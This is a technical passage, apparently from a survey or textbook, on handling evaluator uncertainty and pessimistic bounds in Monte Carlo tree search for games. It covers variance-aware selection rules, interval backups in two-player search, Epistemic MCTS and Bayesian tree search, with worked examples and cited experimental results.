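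Because their rule changes where visits go, Moerland and colleagues choose the final move with the highest average instead of the most visits. Their measure falls only when the program reaches the end of a game, while the margin in a confidence bound also falls when the program scores more unfinished positions. The measure is therefore still 1 for a move with 2,000 visits and no finished games below it. This would make it nearly useless in the opening of a Go game, where it would be 1 for almost every move.

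The spread of a move's scores can also guide the search. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, derives a rule called PUCT-V, which selects the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c₁ · P(s, a) · σ(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) + c₂ · P(s, a) · log N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here σ(s, a) is the standard deviation of the scores backed up through the move, and c₁ and c₂ are constants, √2 and 3 in the original bandit formula. A wider spread raises the bonus. The last term doesn't depend on the spread, so a move whose scores have all been the same so far still gets some exploration.

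In artificial trees, PUCT-V's choices lost less value than PUCT's, and its advantage grew as the trees became deeper and wider. Weichart also used both rules to train networks on simplified Atari games, with 64 simulations per move. Networks trained with PUCT-V did better on two games with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and about the same on the deterministic ones. These tests ran the trained networks without search, so they show that PUCT-V improved training, but not directly that it chooses better moves in a given search.

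KataGo successfully multiplies the exploration bonus by the standard deviation of the scores, but the same method weakened both chess programs tested in Růžička's bachelor's thesis, *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023). He added it to CrazyAra, which plays the chess variant crazyhouse, and to its sister program ClassicAra, which plays ordinary chess. In his tournaments, the modified programs had relative ratings between −217 and −1,079 Elo, and the unmodified programs came first every time.

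This collapse may be partly due to new moves getting too few visits. Růžička points out that if a new move's variance starts at zero, multiplying the bonus by it cancels the whole bonus until the move's second visit. He got better results by adding a term to the usual bonus instead, and his most promising version added half the variance. That version still lost all six final matches against the unmodified programs, by margins ranging from 5.9 Elo, well within the margin of error, to 35.8 Elo, clearly outside it. According to Růžička, the developers of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero also tried several ways of using variance and abandoned them all.

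PUCT-V has a term that doesn't depend on variance, which protects it from this kind of starvation and may partly explain Weichart's better results. The games and programs were also very different, so the two sets of experiments don't directly contradict each other.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

A program can also give uncertain scores less weight in the average. In KataGo, as Růžička describes it, the network learns to predict its own short-term error, meaning the difference between its value for a position and a weighted sum of the values that search gives over the following moves. During play, scores with a smaller predicted error then get more weight.

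In the puzzle, suppose Left's uncertain score of 0.85 gets a quarter of the usual weight. Left's average becomes (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.85) / 2.25 = 0.58, below Right's 0.60. The weighting lowers the average, as a penalty would, only because the uncertain score is high. If the uncertain score were the 0.40 instead, the same weighting would raise Left's average from 0.65 to 0.73, whereas a penalty would lower it. So weighting makes the average less dependent on unreliable scores without making it pessimistic.

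The two methods also differ when all the scores below a move are equally uncertain. The weights then cancel out, so the move's average stays the same, although it has less influence on the positions above. If all of move B's scores were equally uncertain, B, with an estimate of 0.62 and an uncertainty of 0.15, would still rank ahead of move A at 0.55, whereas a penalty with k = 1 puts A ahead.

Růžička ran out of time to train a network with the extra output, so his thesis doesn't test the weighting in play. He compared CrazyAra's immediate evaluations with its evaluations after searching 400 positions, using crazyhouse games between strong human players. The average difference was 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.34, apparently on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. He found this promising because the immediate evaluation is often far from the result of a search. But the weighting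 also requires the network to predict where its large errors will occur, and these figures don't measure whether it can.

According to KataGo's release notes, the search changes in version 1.9 added about 75 Elo in total, but the notes don't list the gain from each technique. From version 1.12, the program's analysis output includes the network's estimates of its own uncertainty about a position.

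## Pessimism in two-player games: whose value is lowered

In a two-player search, the program uses the same stored values to choose its own moves and to predict its opponent's. Subtracting a margin from the program's chance of winning makes the search cautious, but subtracting it from the opponent's chance makes it optimistic, because lowering the opponent's chance raises the program's.

### How a penalty becomes a bonus

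Suppose a program is considering a move to which the opponent has two replies. After Reply 1, the program's chance of winning is 0.60, with no uncertainty. After Reply 2, the evaluator estimates 0.55, with an uncertainty of 0.20. There are no draws, so the opponent's chances are 0.40 and 0.45. Minimax, the standard rule for solving games exactly, assumes that each player picks their own best option. The table shows minimax results with three kinds of penalty at k = 1, with all values given as the program's chance of winning.

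| Penalty | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Predicted reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | Reply 2 | 0.55 |
| Subtracted from the value of whoever is choosing | 0.60 | 0.75 | Reply 1 | 0.60 |
| Subtracted from the program's value | 0.60 | 0.35 | Reply 2 | 0.35 |

In the middle row, the penalty lowers the opponent's estimated chance of winning after Reply 2 from 0.45 to 0.25, so the search predicts Reply 1. The search then values the program's move at 0.60, more than it would without the penalty, because it assumes that the opponent will avoid the position with the least certain estimate.

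This mistake is easy to make because many game programs store each value from the point of view of the player to move and flip it at every level, so that the same code serves both players. A penalty at the leaf can also be applied wrongly. If the network scores a position for the side to move, and the program subtracts the margin before converting the score to its own point of view, it lowers the values of leaves where it is to move and raises the values of leaves where the opponent is to move.

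### Carrying both bounds up the tree

The remedy is to fix one point of view and give every position an interval from L to U for the program's chance of winning. The backup then follows two rules:

- Where the program is to move, L is the highest of the lower bounds below it and U is the highest of the upper bounds.
- Where the opponent is to move, L is the lowest of the lower bounds and U is the lowest of the upper bounds.

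In the example, L is 0.35 and U is 0.60. The middle row of the table had therefore computed the upper bound.

If every leaf's interval contains its true value, so does every interval further up the tree. Suppose a position's options c have true values V(c), with L(c) ≤ V(c) ≤ U(c). Where the program is to move, the position's value V is the highest V(c). Every L(c) is at most V(c), which is at most V, so the highest L(c) is at most V. The option with the highest V(c) has an upper bound of at least V, so the highest U(c) is at least V. Where the opponent is to move, V is the lowest V(c). Every U(c) is at least V(c), which is at least V, so the lowest U(c) is at least V. The option with the lowest V(c) has a lower bound of at most V, so the lowest L(c) is at most V. Repeating this step from the leaves to the root proves the result for the whole tree.

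Kaufmann and Koolen (2017), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*, prove this and note that no narrower interval is possible if we know only that the intervals below are valid. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Two-Fidelity Best-Action Identification for Stochastic Minimax Tree*, show that if every leaf is known to within w, so is every position above. Therefore, as in one-player games, a program that plays the root move with the highest lower bound loses at most 2w against perfect play.

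### B* and score-bounded search

Intervals of this kind are much older than MCTS. *The B\* Tree Search Algorithm* (Berliner, 1978) gave each position an optimistic and a pessimistic value. B* stops when the pessimistic value of one root move is at least as good as the optimistic value of every other. It can reach this point by raising the leading move's lower bound or by reducing the other moves' upper bounds, and it chooses between these strategies each time it returns to the root. Berliner defined optimism from the point of view of the player to move, so the two labels swap at every level: "one side's optimism is the other's pessimism". The swap requires both ends of the interval, so a program that stores only a single lowered value for each mover can't do it.

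Berliner tested B* on 1,600 simulated trees. On trees where an ordinary best-first search needed more than 1,000 positions, the best version of B* needed about a third as many. He also tried bounds that were sometimes wrong, letting 5% of positions have successors with a range 50% wider than their own. This added roughly 5 to 10% to the search effort, an increase he did not consider serious. But that figure doesn't measure how often the search picked the wrong move.

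Cazenave and Saffidine brought the idea to MCTS in *Score Bounded Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, defining both bounds from one player's point of view throughout. The bounds are certain because they come from finished games. Until the search reaches the end of a game, a position's interval runs from the lowest possible score to the highest, and untried moves are given the same full range. The program can skip any of its own moves whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound it has already established.

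The gains were large in small endgames. On a Go position that ends in a standoff, where neither side can capture the other, a solver without bounds needed 541,065 playouts on average. Using bounds to skip moves reduced this to 107,353, and adding a large bonus for moves with a high upper bound reduced it to 9,208. In Connect Four, a small penalty on the upper bound worked best on smaller boards, and the weight on the lower bound hardly mattered. On the full-sized board, with 10,000 playouts per move, the program with bounds scored 114.5 out of 200 against the one without. Guaranteed bounds clearly help a search discard moves, but these results give little support to using the pessimistic bound to choose which moves to explore.

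### The evidence has to cover every reply

When the program is to move, one well-understood option is enough for a good lower bound, even if the alternatives are poorly known, but when the opponent is to move, a single poorly known reply can lower the bound. For example, if 29 replies are worth 0.60 ± 0.02 and a thirtieth is worth 0.60 ± 0.20, the lower bound is 0.40.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the smallest tree that can establish a lower bound at the root. It contains one move at each of the program's positions and every reply at each of the opponent's. With 30 options per position and four moves of lookahead, this tree has 30 × 30 = 900 of the full tree's 810,000 leaves. A search of 800 simulations can't visit all 900, even if it always picks the program's best move.

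Chen and Chen avoid this problem by keeping two intervals for each position, one from its own evaluation and one backed up from its children, and using their overlap. A position with untried replies then still has a usable lower bound, provided the evaluator's margin of error is not understated.

The same asymmetry appears when a program learns from a fixed dataset. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives an example with two moves and two replies. The first move earns 0.25 or 0.50, depending on the reply. The second earns 0.75 after one reply, and the data contain nothing about the other. The first move is better if the missing payoff is 0, but the second is better if it is 1, because the second move then guarantees 0.75. In both cases the data include the best play by both sides, yet more data on the three known outcomes cannot show which move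 is better. A program using lower bounds plays the first move, which gives up 0.50 in guaranteed payoff if the missing payoff is 1.

One practical argument for pessimism is that it needs good data on only one good option. This argument is weaker in games, where Cui and Du prove that the data must cover each player's best strategy against everything the other might do. With such data, the method keeps two sets of values, subtracting the margin for one player and adding it for the other. The program's loss is then at most twice the sum of the margins it would expect to meet if it played its ideal strategy against an opponent who chose replies by the lowered values and so tended toward the positions that the data describe worst.

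Dropping a reply from the search is risky for the same reason. Li, Nguyen and Jun (2026), in *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search*, study how to choose a move after a fixed number of samples in trees one move and one reply deep. They point out that discarding the reply that refutes a bad move makes the move look better than it is. Their algorithm sometimes discards the whole move instead. Likewise, if a penalty leaves one of the opponent's moves with too few visits, the program may never find the refutation.

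### Averages of lower bounds

If a program uses the usual mean backup and lowers every leaf score from its own side's perspective, each position's value becomes an average of lower bounds, weighted by visits.

Where the program is to move, this average can't exceed the true value of the best move if the lower bounds are valid, because each bound is at most the true value of its own move, which is at most that of the best move. The average may still be lower than it needs to be.

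When the opponent is to move, the position is worth only as much as the reply that is worst for the program, and an average over the replies can exceed that. Suppose Reply 2 is worth 0.40, well inside its interval. With equal visits to the two replies, the average of their lower bounds is (0.60 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.475, which is too high to be a lower bound on the position's value. The average falls to 0.40 only if Reply 2 gets at least 80% of the visits. If the search selects the opponent's replies by the program's lowered values, visits drift towards Reply 2 and the average falls towards 0.35. If it selects them by the opponent's own lowered values, visits drift towards Reply 1 and the average approaches 0.60.

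Leela Zero's lower confidence bound can have the same problem, because each root move leads to a position where the opponent chooses the next move. Until most of the visits go to the opponent's best reply, the root move's average value can be too high by more than the margin that the bound subtracts.

Where averages are valid, they allow a narrower margin. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) prove in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* that the average of the pooled samples from several options, minus a suitable margin, is a valid lower bound on the value of the best option. By symmetry, the average plus a margin is a valid upper bound on the value of the worst. Ten equally good moves with 100 playouts each provide 1,000 playouts in total, so the pooled margin is roughly a third as wide as the margin for any single move.

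Pooling can't show that all the opponent's replies are harmless, so proving a move sound takes many more samples than refuting it. By Kaufmann and colleagues' formula, if the noise is normal and the required confidence is high, showing that ten replies all lie 0.1 above some threshold takes about ten times as many samples as showing that one lies 0.1 below it.

### Choosing a move from intervals

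Kaufmann and Koolen turn the interval rule into a complete search method. In their model the tree is fixed, and each leaf returns a random win or loss whose average is the leaf's true value. They treat the choice of root move as a best-arm problem, the statistical task of finding the best of several random options with few samples. The deeper parts of the tree affect this problem only through the root moves' intervals.

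Each leaf gets an interval around its average, with a margin much like the Hoeffding margin described earlier. The program carries these intervals up to the root moves, then picks a leader and a challenger. In one version of the method, the leader is the move with the highest estimate, and the challenger is the other move with the highest upper bound. The program follows whichever of the two has the wider interval down the tree. At its own positions it chooses the move with the highest upper bound, and at the opponent's it chooses the move with the lowest lower bound. It samples the leaf it reaches and updates the intervals above it. The program stops and plays the leader when the challenger's upper bound is less than ε above the leader's lower bound.

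As it descends the tree, the search estimates each move optimistically for the player making it, which is the opposite of the faulty penalty in the first example. It uses a pessimistic estimate only at the root, to decide when the leading move is good enough to play.

The method returns a move within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from the validity of the intervals: the leader is worth at least its lower bound, which is within ε of everything its rivals could be worth. With high probability, the number of samples is also at most about

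8 · ln(number of leaves / δ) · the sum over all leaves of 1 / (largest gap)²

plus smaller terms. A leaf's largest gap is the greatest of three numbers: ε, the difference between the two best root moves, and the biggest change in value between one position and the next on the way to the leaf. A big change means that one side has blundered, so a rough estimate of the leaf will do. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.1, the formula allows about 7,400 samples for a leaf with a gap of 0.1, but only about 460 for a gap of 0.4.

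Kaufmann and Koolen compared two versions of their method with FindTopWinner, an earlier algorithm that samples leaves evenly and eliminates the clearly irrelevant ones. On 10,000 random trees with ten options per position and three levels, the new versions averaged about 142,000 and 143,000 samples, and FindTopWinner averaged about 2.25 million. None of the three made an error, although the setting allowed a 10% error rate, so the margins were wider than necessary. On a smaller tree with three moves and three replies to each, the new versions used about 2,400 samples, roughly as many as the specialized method from *Maximin Action Identification* (2016), which handles only one move followed by one reply.

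For that smaller tree, Kaufmann and Koolen also calculated how an ideal algorithm would divide its samples. About 52% would go to the best move, spread over all three replies, because any of them could refute it. The rest would go only to the strongest reply to each of the other two moves, since one good reply is enough to rule a move out.

These results show that pessimistic bounds can be valid and practical to compute in a game tree, but the model relies on favorable assumptions. Its samples are correct on average, unlike a value network's scores, and 142,000 samples over 1,000 leaves, or about 142 each, is far more than most programs use for each position at the edge of the tree. Chen and Chen allow for a fast evaluator that is biased, alongside a slow one that is correct on average, and in simulated trees their method needed substantially fewer samples than Kaufmann and Koolen's. However,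 it requires a known limit on the fast evaluator's error at each depth. One way they suggest to get this limit is to add up the errors made at each step until the end of the game, but the total, like the margins in the sequential guarantee, can become too large to rule anything out.

### Does the opponent know what the program doesn't?

One could object that the correct rule is too pessimistic. The value of 0.35 in the first example assumes that Reply 2 is as bad for the program as its margin allows and that the opponent will play it. A real opponent may be as unsure about the position as the program is.

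If Reply 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.35 or 0.75, an opponent who knows which value is correct plays Reply 2 when it is worth 0.35 and Reply 1 otherwise, so the program averages (0.35 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.475. An opponent who has only the program's estimates plays Reply 2 every time, and the program averages 0.55. The lower bound of 0.35 is below both averages because it describes the worst case.

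The difference can change the program's move. If the program has an alternative worth exactly 0.50, it will choose that alternative when it uses the lower bound, which is right against the informed opponent but wrong against the equally ignorant one. A program that uses lower bounds will tend to avoid positions where the opponent has unclear options, even when the opponent is likely to mishandle them.

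With many replies, though, the same rule can set the value too high. Suppose ten replies each have an estimate of 0.60 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. An opponent who knows the true values will choose the lowest, which averages about 0.52 by Smith and Winkler's figures, but subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.55. The optimizer's curse here favors the opponent, so a larger k is needed.

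Assuming a well-informed opponent is reasonable when the opponent is stronger or has had the chance to study the program's weaknesses, as the attackers trained against KataGo had. It is also reasonable when a single loss would do serious harm, since the lower bound then holds whatever the opponent knows. Even an equal opponent has some advantage, because it replies after seeing the program's move and can use its whole search on the resulting position. The assumption is harder to defend in self-play, where both sides use the same network, or against a clearly weaker player. It doesn't apply to dice rolls, which are random, so the program can average the lower bounds using the known probabilities and still get a valid lower bound.

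Intermediate assumptions about the opponent are also possible. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) describes Penumbra, a program for a chess variant in which players can't see the opponent's pieces directly. One setting controls the share of simulated games in which the modelled opponent gets better information than usual, which makes risky play easier to punish. In a separate comparison, Penumbra did better when it modelled its opponents with a stronger policy than when it modelled them more accurately. This is modest evidence for overrating an opponent somewhat, and it comes from a game with hidden information.

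## Carrying the evaluator's uncertainty up the tree

Combining bounds in a tree requires a margin for every leaf, but an ordinary value network returns only a value. Epistemic MCTS (Oren et al., ICLR 2025) also estimates the network's uncertainty at each leaf and carries that estimate up the tree with the value. Oren and colleagues designed the method to help programs explore, so it adds the uncertainty to a move's value. Subtracting it instead would make the search pessimistic.

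### How Epistemic MCTS works

When the search reaches a new leaf, the program estimates the leaf's value and the variance of that value, which measures the evaluator's uncertainty. If the program has also had to learn the environment's rewards, each reward on the path has a variance too.

The backup adds these variances together. For a path of T steps that ends at a leaf, the variance of the score is

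Var(score) = Var(R₀) + γ² · Var(R₁) + … + γ²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾ · Var(Rᴛ₋₁) + γ²ᵀ · Var(V)

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the learned rewards, V is the leaf's value, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula squares γ because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Suppose γ is 0.9, the path has two learned rewards with standard deviations of 0.05, and the leaf's standard deviation is 0.20. The variance is then 0.0025 + 0.0020 + 0.0262 = 0.0308, so the standard deviation is about 0.18. In a game with known rules, the reward terms are zero, so only the leaf's variance remains.

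For each move on the path, the program then takes the average standard deviation of all the scores that have come back through it:

σ(s, a) = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N) / N(s, a)

Selection works as before, except that Q(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) replaces Q(s, a). A positive β makes the search favor moves that lead to poorly known positions, while setting β to zero gives ordinary MCTS.

### Why it averages standard deviations

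If the errors in N scores were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N. But one network produces all the scores in a search, so its errors may well point in the same direction. Oren and colleagues therefore use a bound that holds however the errors are related. The covariance of two scores is never larger than the product of their standard deviations, so

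Var(average) = (1/N²) · Σ Cov(scoreᵢ, scoreⱼ) ≤ (1/N²) · Σ σᵢσⱼ = (average of the σᵢ)²

where both sums run over all pairs i and j. The average standard deviation is thus an upper limit on the uncertainty of the average score, and the two are equal when the errors are fully correlated.

The three visits to Left in the earlier puzzle show the calculation:

| Visit to Left | Score | Standard deviation |
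|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.113 |

Right has an average score of 0.60 and an average standard deviation of 0.02. With β = 1, Left gets 0.76 and Right 0.62, so the uncertainty adds to Left's lead. With β = −1, Left gets 0.54 and Right 0.58, so Right goes ahead.

If the errors were independent, Left's uncertainty would be √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.100, which is not much lower than 0.113. The choice of rule matters far more after many visits. If 300 scores each have a standard deviation of 0.15, averaging the standard deviations gives 0.15, but the formula for independent errors gives 0.009. A program using that formula would apply almost no penalty to a heavily searched branch, even if the network made the same mistake throughout it.

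The values 0.54 and 0.58 match those from the leaf penalty described earlier because rewards are known and there is no discounting. Under those conditions, subtracting the average uncertainty from the average score gives the same result as subtracting each leaf's uncertainty before averaging. Storing the score and uncertainty separately is more flexible. A program could use a positive β while searching and a negative one when choosing its move. In a two-player game, it could flip the value at alternate levels and still subtract the uncertainty from its own side's chances.

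### What happens on long lines

Errors can also be correlated along a single path. Adding variances is correct if the errors in the rewards and the leaf value are independent. Oren and colleagues consider this plausible for a table of separate estimates, but not in general for deep networks. For correlated errors, they suggest adding the standard deviations, which gives an upper limit on the standard deviation of the total.

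With no discounting and the same uncertainty at every step, the total uncertainty over d steps grows as √d if the errors are independent and as d if they are fully correlated. The table shows the totals for a standard deviation of 0.02 per step.

| Steps | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Suppose a program using β = −1 has to choose between a 4-step plan with an estimated value of 0.60 and a 25-step plan with an estimated value of 0.80. If it treats the errors as independent, it lowers the values to 0.56 and 0.70 and picks the longer plan. If it treats them as fully correlated, it lowers the values to 0.52 and 0.30 and picks the shorter one. Assuming full correlation makes the program reject a good plan unnecessarily when the true correlation is low, while assuming independence makes the penalty up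 to five times too small when the correlation is high.

Discounting limits the growth. With γ = 0.95, the total can't exceed 0.064 for independent errors or 0.40 for fully correlated ones, however long the plan is. Knowing the rules helps even more, because only the leaf evaluation then adds uncertainty. A 30-move line has no penalty if it ends in a finished game, and even a two-move line may have a large one if it ends in an unfamiliar position.

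When a program learns the rules, an error early in a line can also make every later position wrong. Oren and colleagues propose treating everything after the first unfamiliar step as maximally uncertain, although their exploring programs did well without this. In a pessimistic search, that treatment would rule out nearly every plan that includes an unfamiliar step.

### Where the leaf's uncertainty comes from

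All of this depends on having a sensible variance at the leaf. There are several common ways to estimate one.

| Method | What the program does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Trains several networks and measures how far their values differ | Mistakes that all the networks share, perhaps because they learned from the same games |
| Dropout | Evaluates the position several times with random parts of one network switched off | Mistakes that remain whichever parts are off |
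| Visit or hash counts | Counts how often training included this position, or positions with the same hash (a short code computed from the position) | Wrong values for common positions |
| Random network distillation | Trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and measures the copying error | New positions where the copy happens to be accurate |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | Trains a network to predict the total uncertainty along the moves ahead | Positions unlike those used to train this network |

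Ensembles and dropout measure disagreement about the value itself. Ensembles require training and running several networks, which takes a lot of computation in a search that evaluates thousands of leaves. Dropout needs only one trained network, but that network still has to evaluate each leaf several times. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) uses dropout for a reward model that scores reasoning steps, because sampling directly from all the networks that fit the data would be intractable. The spread of dropout's estimates depends partly on how much of the network the program switches off, so it may not match the size of their errors.

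Counts and random network distillation measure how new a position is, not how wrong its value estimate is. A chess position may be new to the network but easy to judge because one side is a queen ahead. Another may have come up thousands of times in training and still have the wrong value estimate.

A familiar position can also have an uncertain value if it leads to unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue and colleagues introduced in 2018, accounts for this with the recursion

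u(s, a) = η(s, a) + γ² · (average u at the next position)

Here η is the local uncertainty of the current step, from counts or random network distillation, and u is an estimated upper bound on the variance of the value. The average is over the moves that the program's policy would make next. For example, if η is 0 at the current step, 1 at the next step and 0 after that, then u at the current step is 0.81 when γ is 0.9. The program trains a network to predict u much as it trains its value network. Because the equation adds variances, a constant η makes the standard deviation grow with √d when there is no discounting.

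The network that predicts u can be wrong about unfamiliar positions, so Oren and colleagues use the larger of its prediction and η / (1 − γ²). The second value is what the total uncertainty would be if every later step were as uncertain as the current one. A new position therefore gets a high uncertainty even if the network's prediction is low, provided η correctly identifies it as new.

### When every position looks new

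In the bachelor's thesis *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, Vadocz (2024) applied Epistemic MCTS to Tak, a two-player board game without dice or hidden information, and found it hard to identify new positions. He first tried random network distillation. During training, the copying error fell at about the same pace for positions the network had trained on and positions it hadn't. The error differed less between these two groups than between inputs with large and small values. Changing the networks and rescaling their inputs didn't solve the problem, so he abandoned the method.

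Vadocz then compared two kinds of hash. The first was nearly exact and almost always gave different positions different codes. The second, SimHash, tends to give similar positions the same code, so seeing one position can make others count as seen. He removed certain positions from the training data and checked whether each hash still marked them as new. SimHash soon marked most of the removed early positions as seen, but far fewer of the late ones. The nearly exact hash correctly marked both groups as new, but when Vadocz generated games with random moves, it also marked almost every position as new after the first few moves.

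Both hashes led the program to visit a wider variety of positions in training, but neither made it stronger. The ratings were fairly precise because they came from about 10,000 games for each saved version of the program, but each setting had only one to three training runs. The strongest exploration setting, which may have made the program slightly weaker, had only one.

These results also matter for pessimism, although Vadocz didn't test it. With the exact hash, nearly all leaves beyond the first few moves would get the same penalty, so the order of the moves wouldn't change. With SimHash, the program would apply little or no penalty to early positions it had never seen. A useful estimator for a large game has to generalize, but only to positions where the value network also generalizes.

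Vadocz also avoided the sign problem of two-player games by adding the uncertainty bonus only at his program's own moves. He used the ordinary rule for the opponent's moves, because adding a bonus there would have meant assuming that the opponent also wanted to explore.

### Tests in programming and Deep Sea

Oren and colleagues tested exploration on tasks with rewards so rare that an agent acting randomly would almost never find one. In the first task, the agent writes code in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given address if the result is zero or less. The agent writes one number at a time, choosing from 16 options, and gets a reward of 1 only if the finished code passes every test.

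The easier task was to output the negative of each positive input. Its shortest known solution has two numbers, and there are 256 possibilities of that length. The harder task was to output each input unchanged. Its shortest known solution has six numbers, which gives about 16 million possibilities. Over 15 training runs, AlphaZero with Epistemic MCTS solved the harder task with far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero.

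The choice of uncertainty estimate also mattered here. One version counted complete states, including all the code written so far. The other counted only the input and output of an example, before and after running the code, so it treated two pieces of code with the same effect as equally familiar. The second version found a correct program much sooner, but unlike SimHash's grouping of positions in Tak, its grouping relied on knowledge of what mattered for the task.

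The second test was Deep Sea, a standard exploration problem on a square grid. The program starts in the top left corner, and each step moves it down one row and either left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and each step to the right carries a small penalty. On a 40 by 40 grid, a program moving at random would reach the reward less than once in 500 billion attempts.

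Oren and colleagues tested whether carrying uncertainty through the tree helps by comparing three kinds of program. One used Epistemic MCTS, another used ordinary search and then added a single prediction of uncertainty to the value of each possible move, and the third used no uncertainty estimates. The table shows the average number of steps before a program first reached the reward on the 40-by-40 grid, counting only the runs that reached it, and the share of runs that did.

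| Knowledge of the rules and source of uncertainty | Epistemic MCTS | Single prediction | No uncertainty estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules, random network distillation | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) | None reached it |
| Learned rules, exact counts | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) | None reached it |
| Learned rules trained to predict exact positions, random network distillation | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) | None reached it |

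Epistemic MCTS needed between a third and a half fewer steps than the single prediction, although the results varied widely between runs. Maps of the estimated uncertainty suggest this was because combining predictions from many positions in the tree pointed more consistently towards unexplored parts of the grid. This is good evidence that searching improves the uncertainty estimate, which could also benefit a pessimistic program.

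But novelty is easy to measure in Deep Sea. The grid has fewer than 1,000 reachable positions, and the version with exact counts tracked them using the true rules. On simplified Atari games, with counts that didn't suit the task, Epistemic MCTS did about as well as ordinary AlphaZero.

### Turning the bonus into a penalty

Oren and colleagues propose two pessimistic uses for their method. A program could search with a negative β, or it could subtract the uncertainty from the values used to train its network, so that the network learns fewer overestimates. They tested neither, and as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have run Epistemic MCTS with a negative β.

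The exploration results are only indirect evidence for pessimism, because exploration corrects many errors in the uncertainty estimates. If the estimated uncertainty of a position is too high, an exploring program visits the position, collects data and lowers the estimate. A pessimistic program avoids the position and may never collect the data that would show it was safe. If the estimate is too low, an exploring program may overlook something useful, while a pessimistic one may play a losing move.

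Exploration also depends less on the exact size of the uncertainty than a lower bound does, because it mainly needs new positions to get higher uncertainty estimates than familiar ones. In Deep Sea, Oren and colleagues chose β separately for each model, using 10 for two of them and 1 for the third, so that the program would keep exploring until it had searched the whole grid. They also scaled the output of random network distillation so that new positions' uncertainty would clearly outweigh the small costs of moving. These choices are reasonable for exploration, but they don't establish the statistical coverage that a lower bound needs.

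The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over either. Oren and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of the best policy is no higher than

the maximum over all policies of (estimated value + standard deviation / √δ)

The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, only to the best policy. Including other policies in the maximum can only raise the upper bound, so it remains valid. A lower bound, as shown earlier, must allow for overestimates of every policy the program might pick, so its margins would have to be wider.

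Even for a single policy, this inequality gives wide margins. At 95% confidence, the multiplier is 1/√0.05 = 4.47, so Left's margin would be 4.47 × 0.113 = 0.51, about half the range between a certain loss and a certain win.

### Bayesian tree search

Keeping a distribution at every position is an older idea than modern value networks. *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Tesauro, Rajan and Segal, 2012; first presented in 2010) gives each leaf a prior distribution for its chance of winning and updates it with the results of random playouts. For example, a leaf with a uniform prior that then has three wins and one loss gets a distribution with an average of 4/6, or about 0.67.

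Where the program is to move, the position's distribution is that of the highest value among its moves. If the moves' values are independent, the probability that they are all below x is the product of the probabilities that each is below x. Where the opponent is to move, the same reasoning gives the distribution of the lowest value. The search then selects the move with the highest μ + σ · √(2 ln N), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the move's distribution and N is the total number of visits.

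In simulated trees with known answers, this method made substantially smaller errors than UCT, then the standard search rule, and was more than ten times as good in some trees where the number of moves varied from position to position. But it took more computing time per simulation, so its advantage is greatest when playouts are slow.

The independence assumption has a large effect. Suppose two moves each have an estimated value of 0.50, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the better move is worth 0.556 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.083. If the errors are fully correlated, the mean and standard deviation stay at 0.50 and 0.10. A program that treated a value network's correlated errors as independent would therefore overestimate the better move's value and underestimate its uncertainty, and the effect would build up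 over many levels. Tesauro and colleagues' formulas can include correlations between moves, but their experiments don't use this option.

*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) applies similar methods to a neural network's uncertainty. In its example, one action is worth 15 ± 10 and another 20 ± 2. An ordinary search concentrates on the second, while the paper's search explores the first more often because it could be worth as much as 25.

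Greshler and colleagues tested the approach on two video-game environments, Maze and Leaper, using levels the networks had not trained on. When the uncertainty estimates were accurate, Bayesian search clearly beat MCTS, even though it also assumed independent errors. Estimates from two popular learned methods were not accurate enough to improve planning.

This result helps explain why Epistemic MCTS succeeded in Deep Sea but not in Tak. In Deep Sea, a program can find the reward by detecting which squares are new. In an unfamiliar maze, every position is new in some sense, and the program has to identify where its value estimates are badly wrong. A pessimistic search also has to do this, which is harder than detecting new squares.

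### Wasserstein MCTS

Wasserstein MCTS also carries a standard deviation up the tree, but its standard deviation measures something different. *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (Dam, Stenger and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for environments with a lot of randomness or hidden information. It gives every position and every move a normal distribution.

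The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the first into the second. A position's distribution is the one with the smallest average distance from the distributions of its moves, weighted by visits. With the version of the distance that Dam and colleagues use, this leads to two simple formulas:

mean of the position = ( Σ w(a) · m(a)ᵖ )^(1/p)

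standard deviation of the position = ( Σ w(a) · σ(a)ᵖ )^(1/p)

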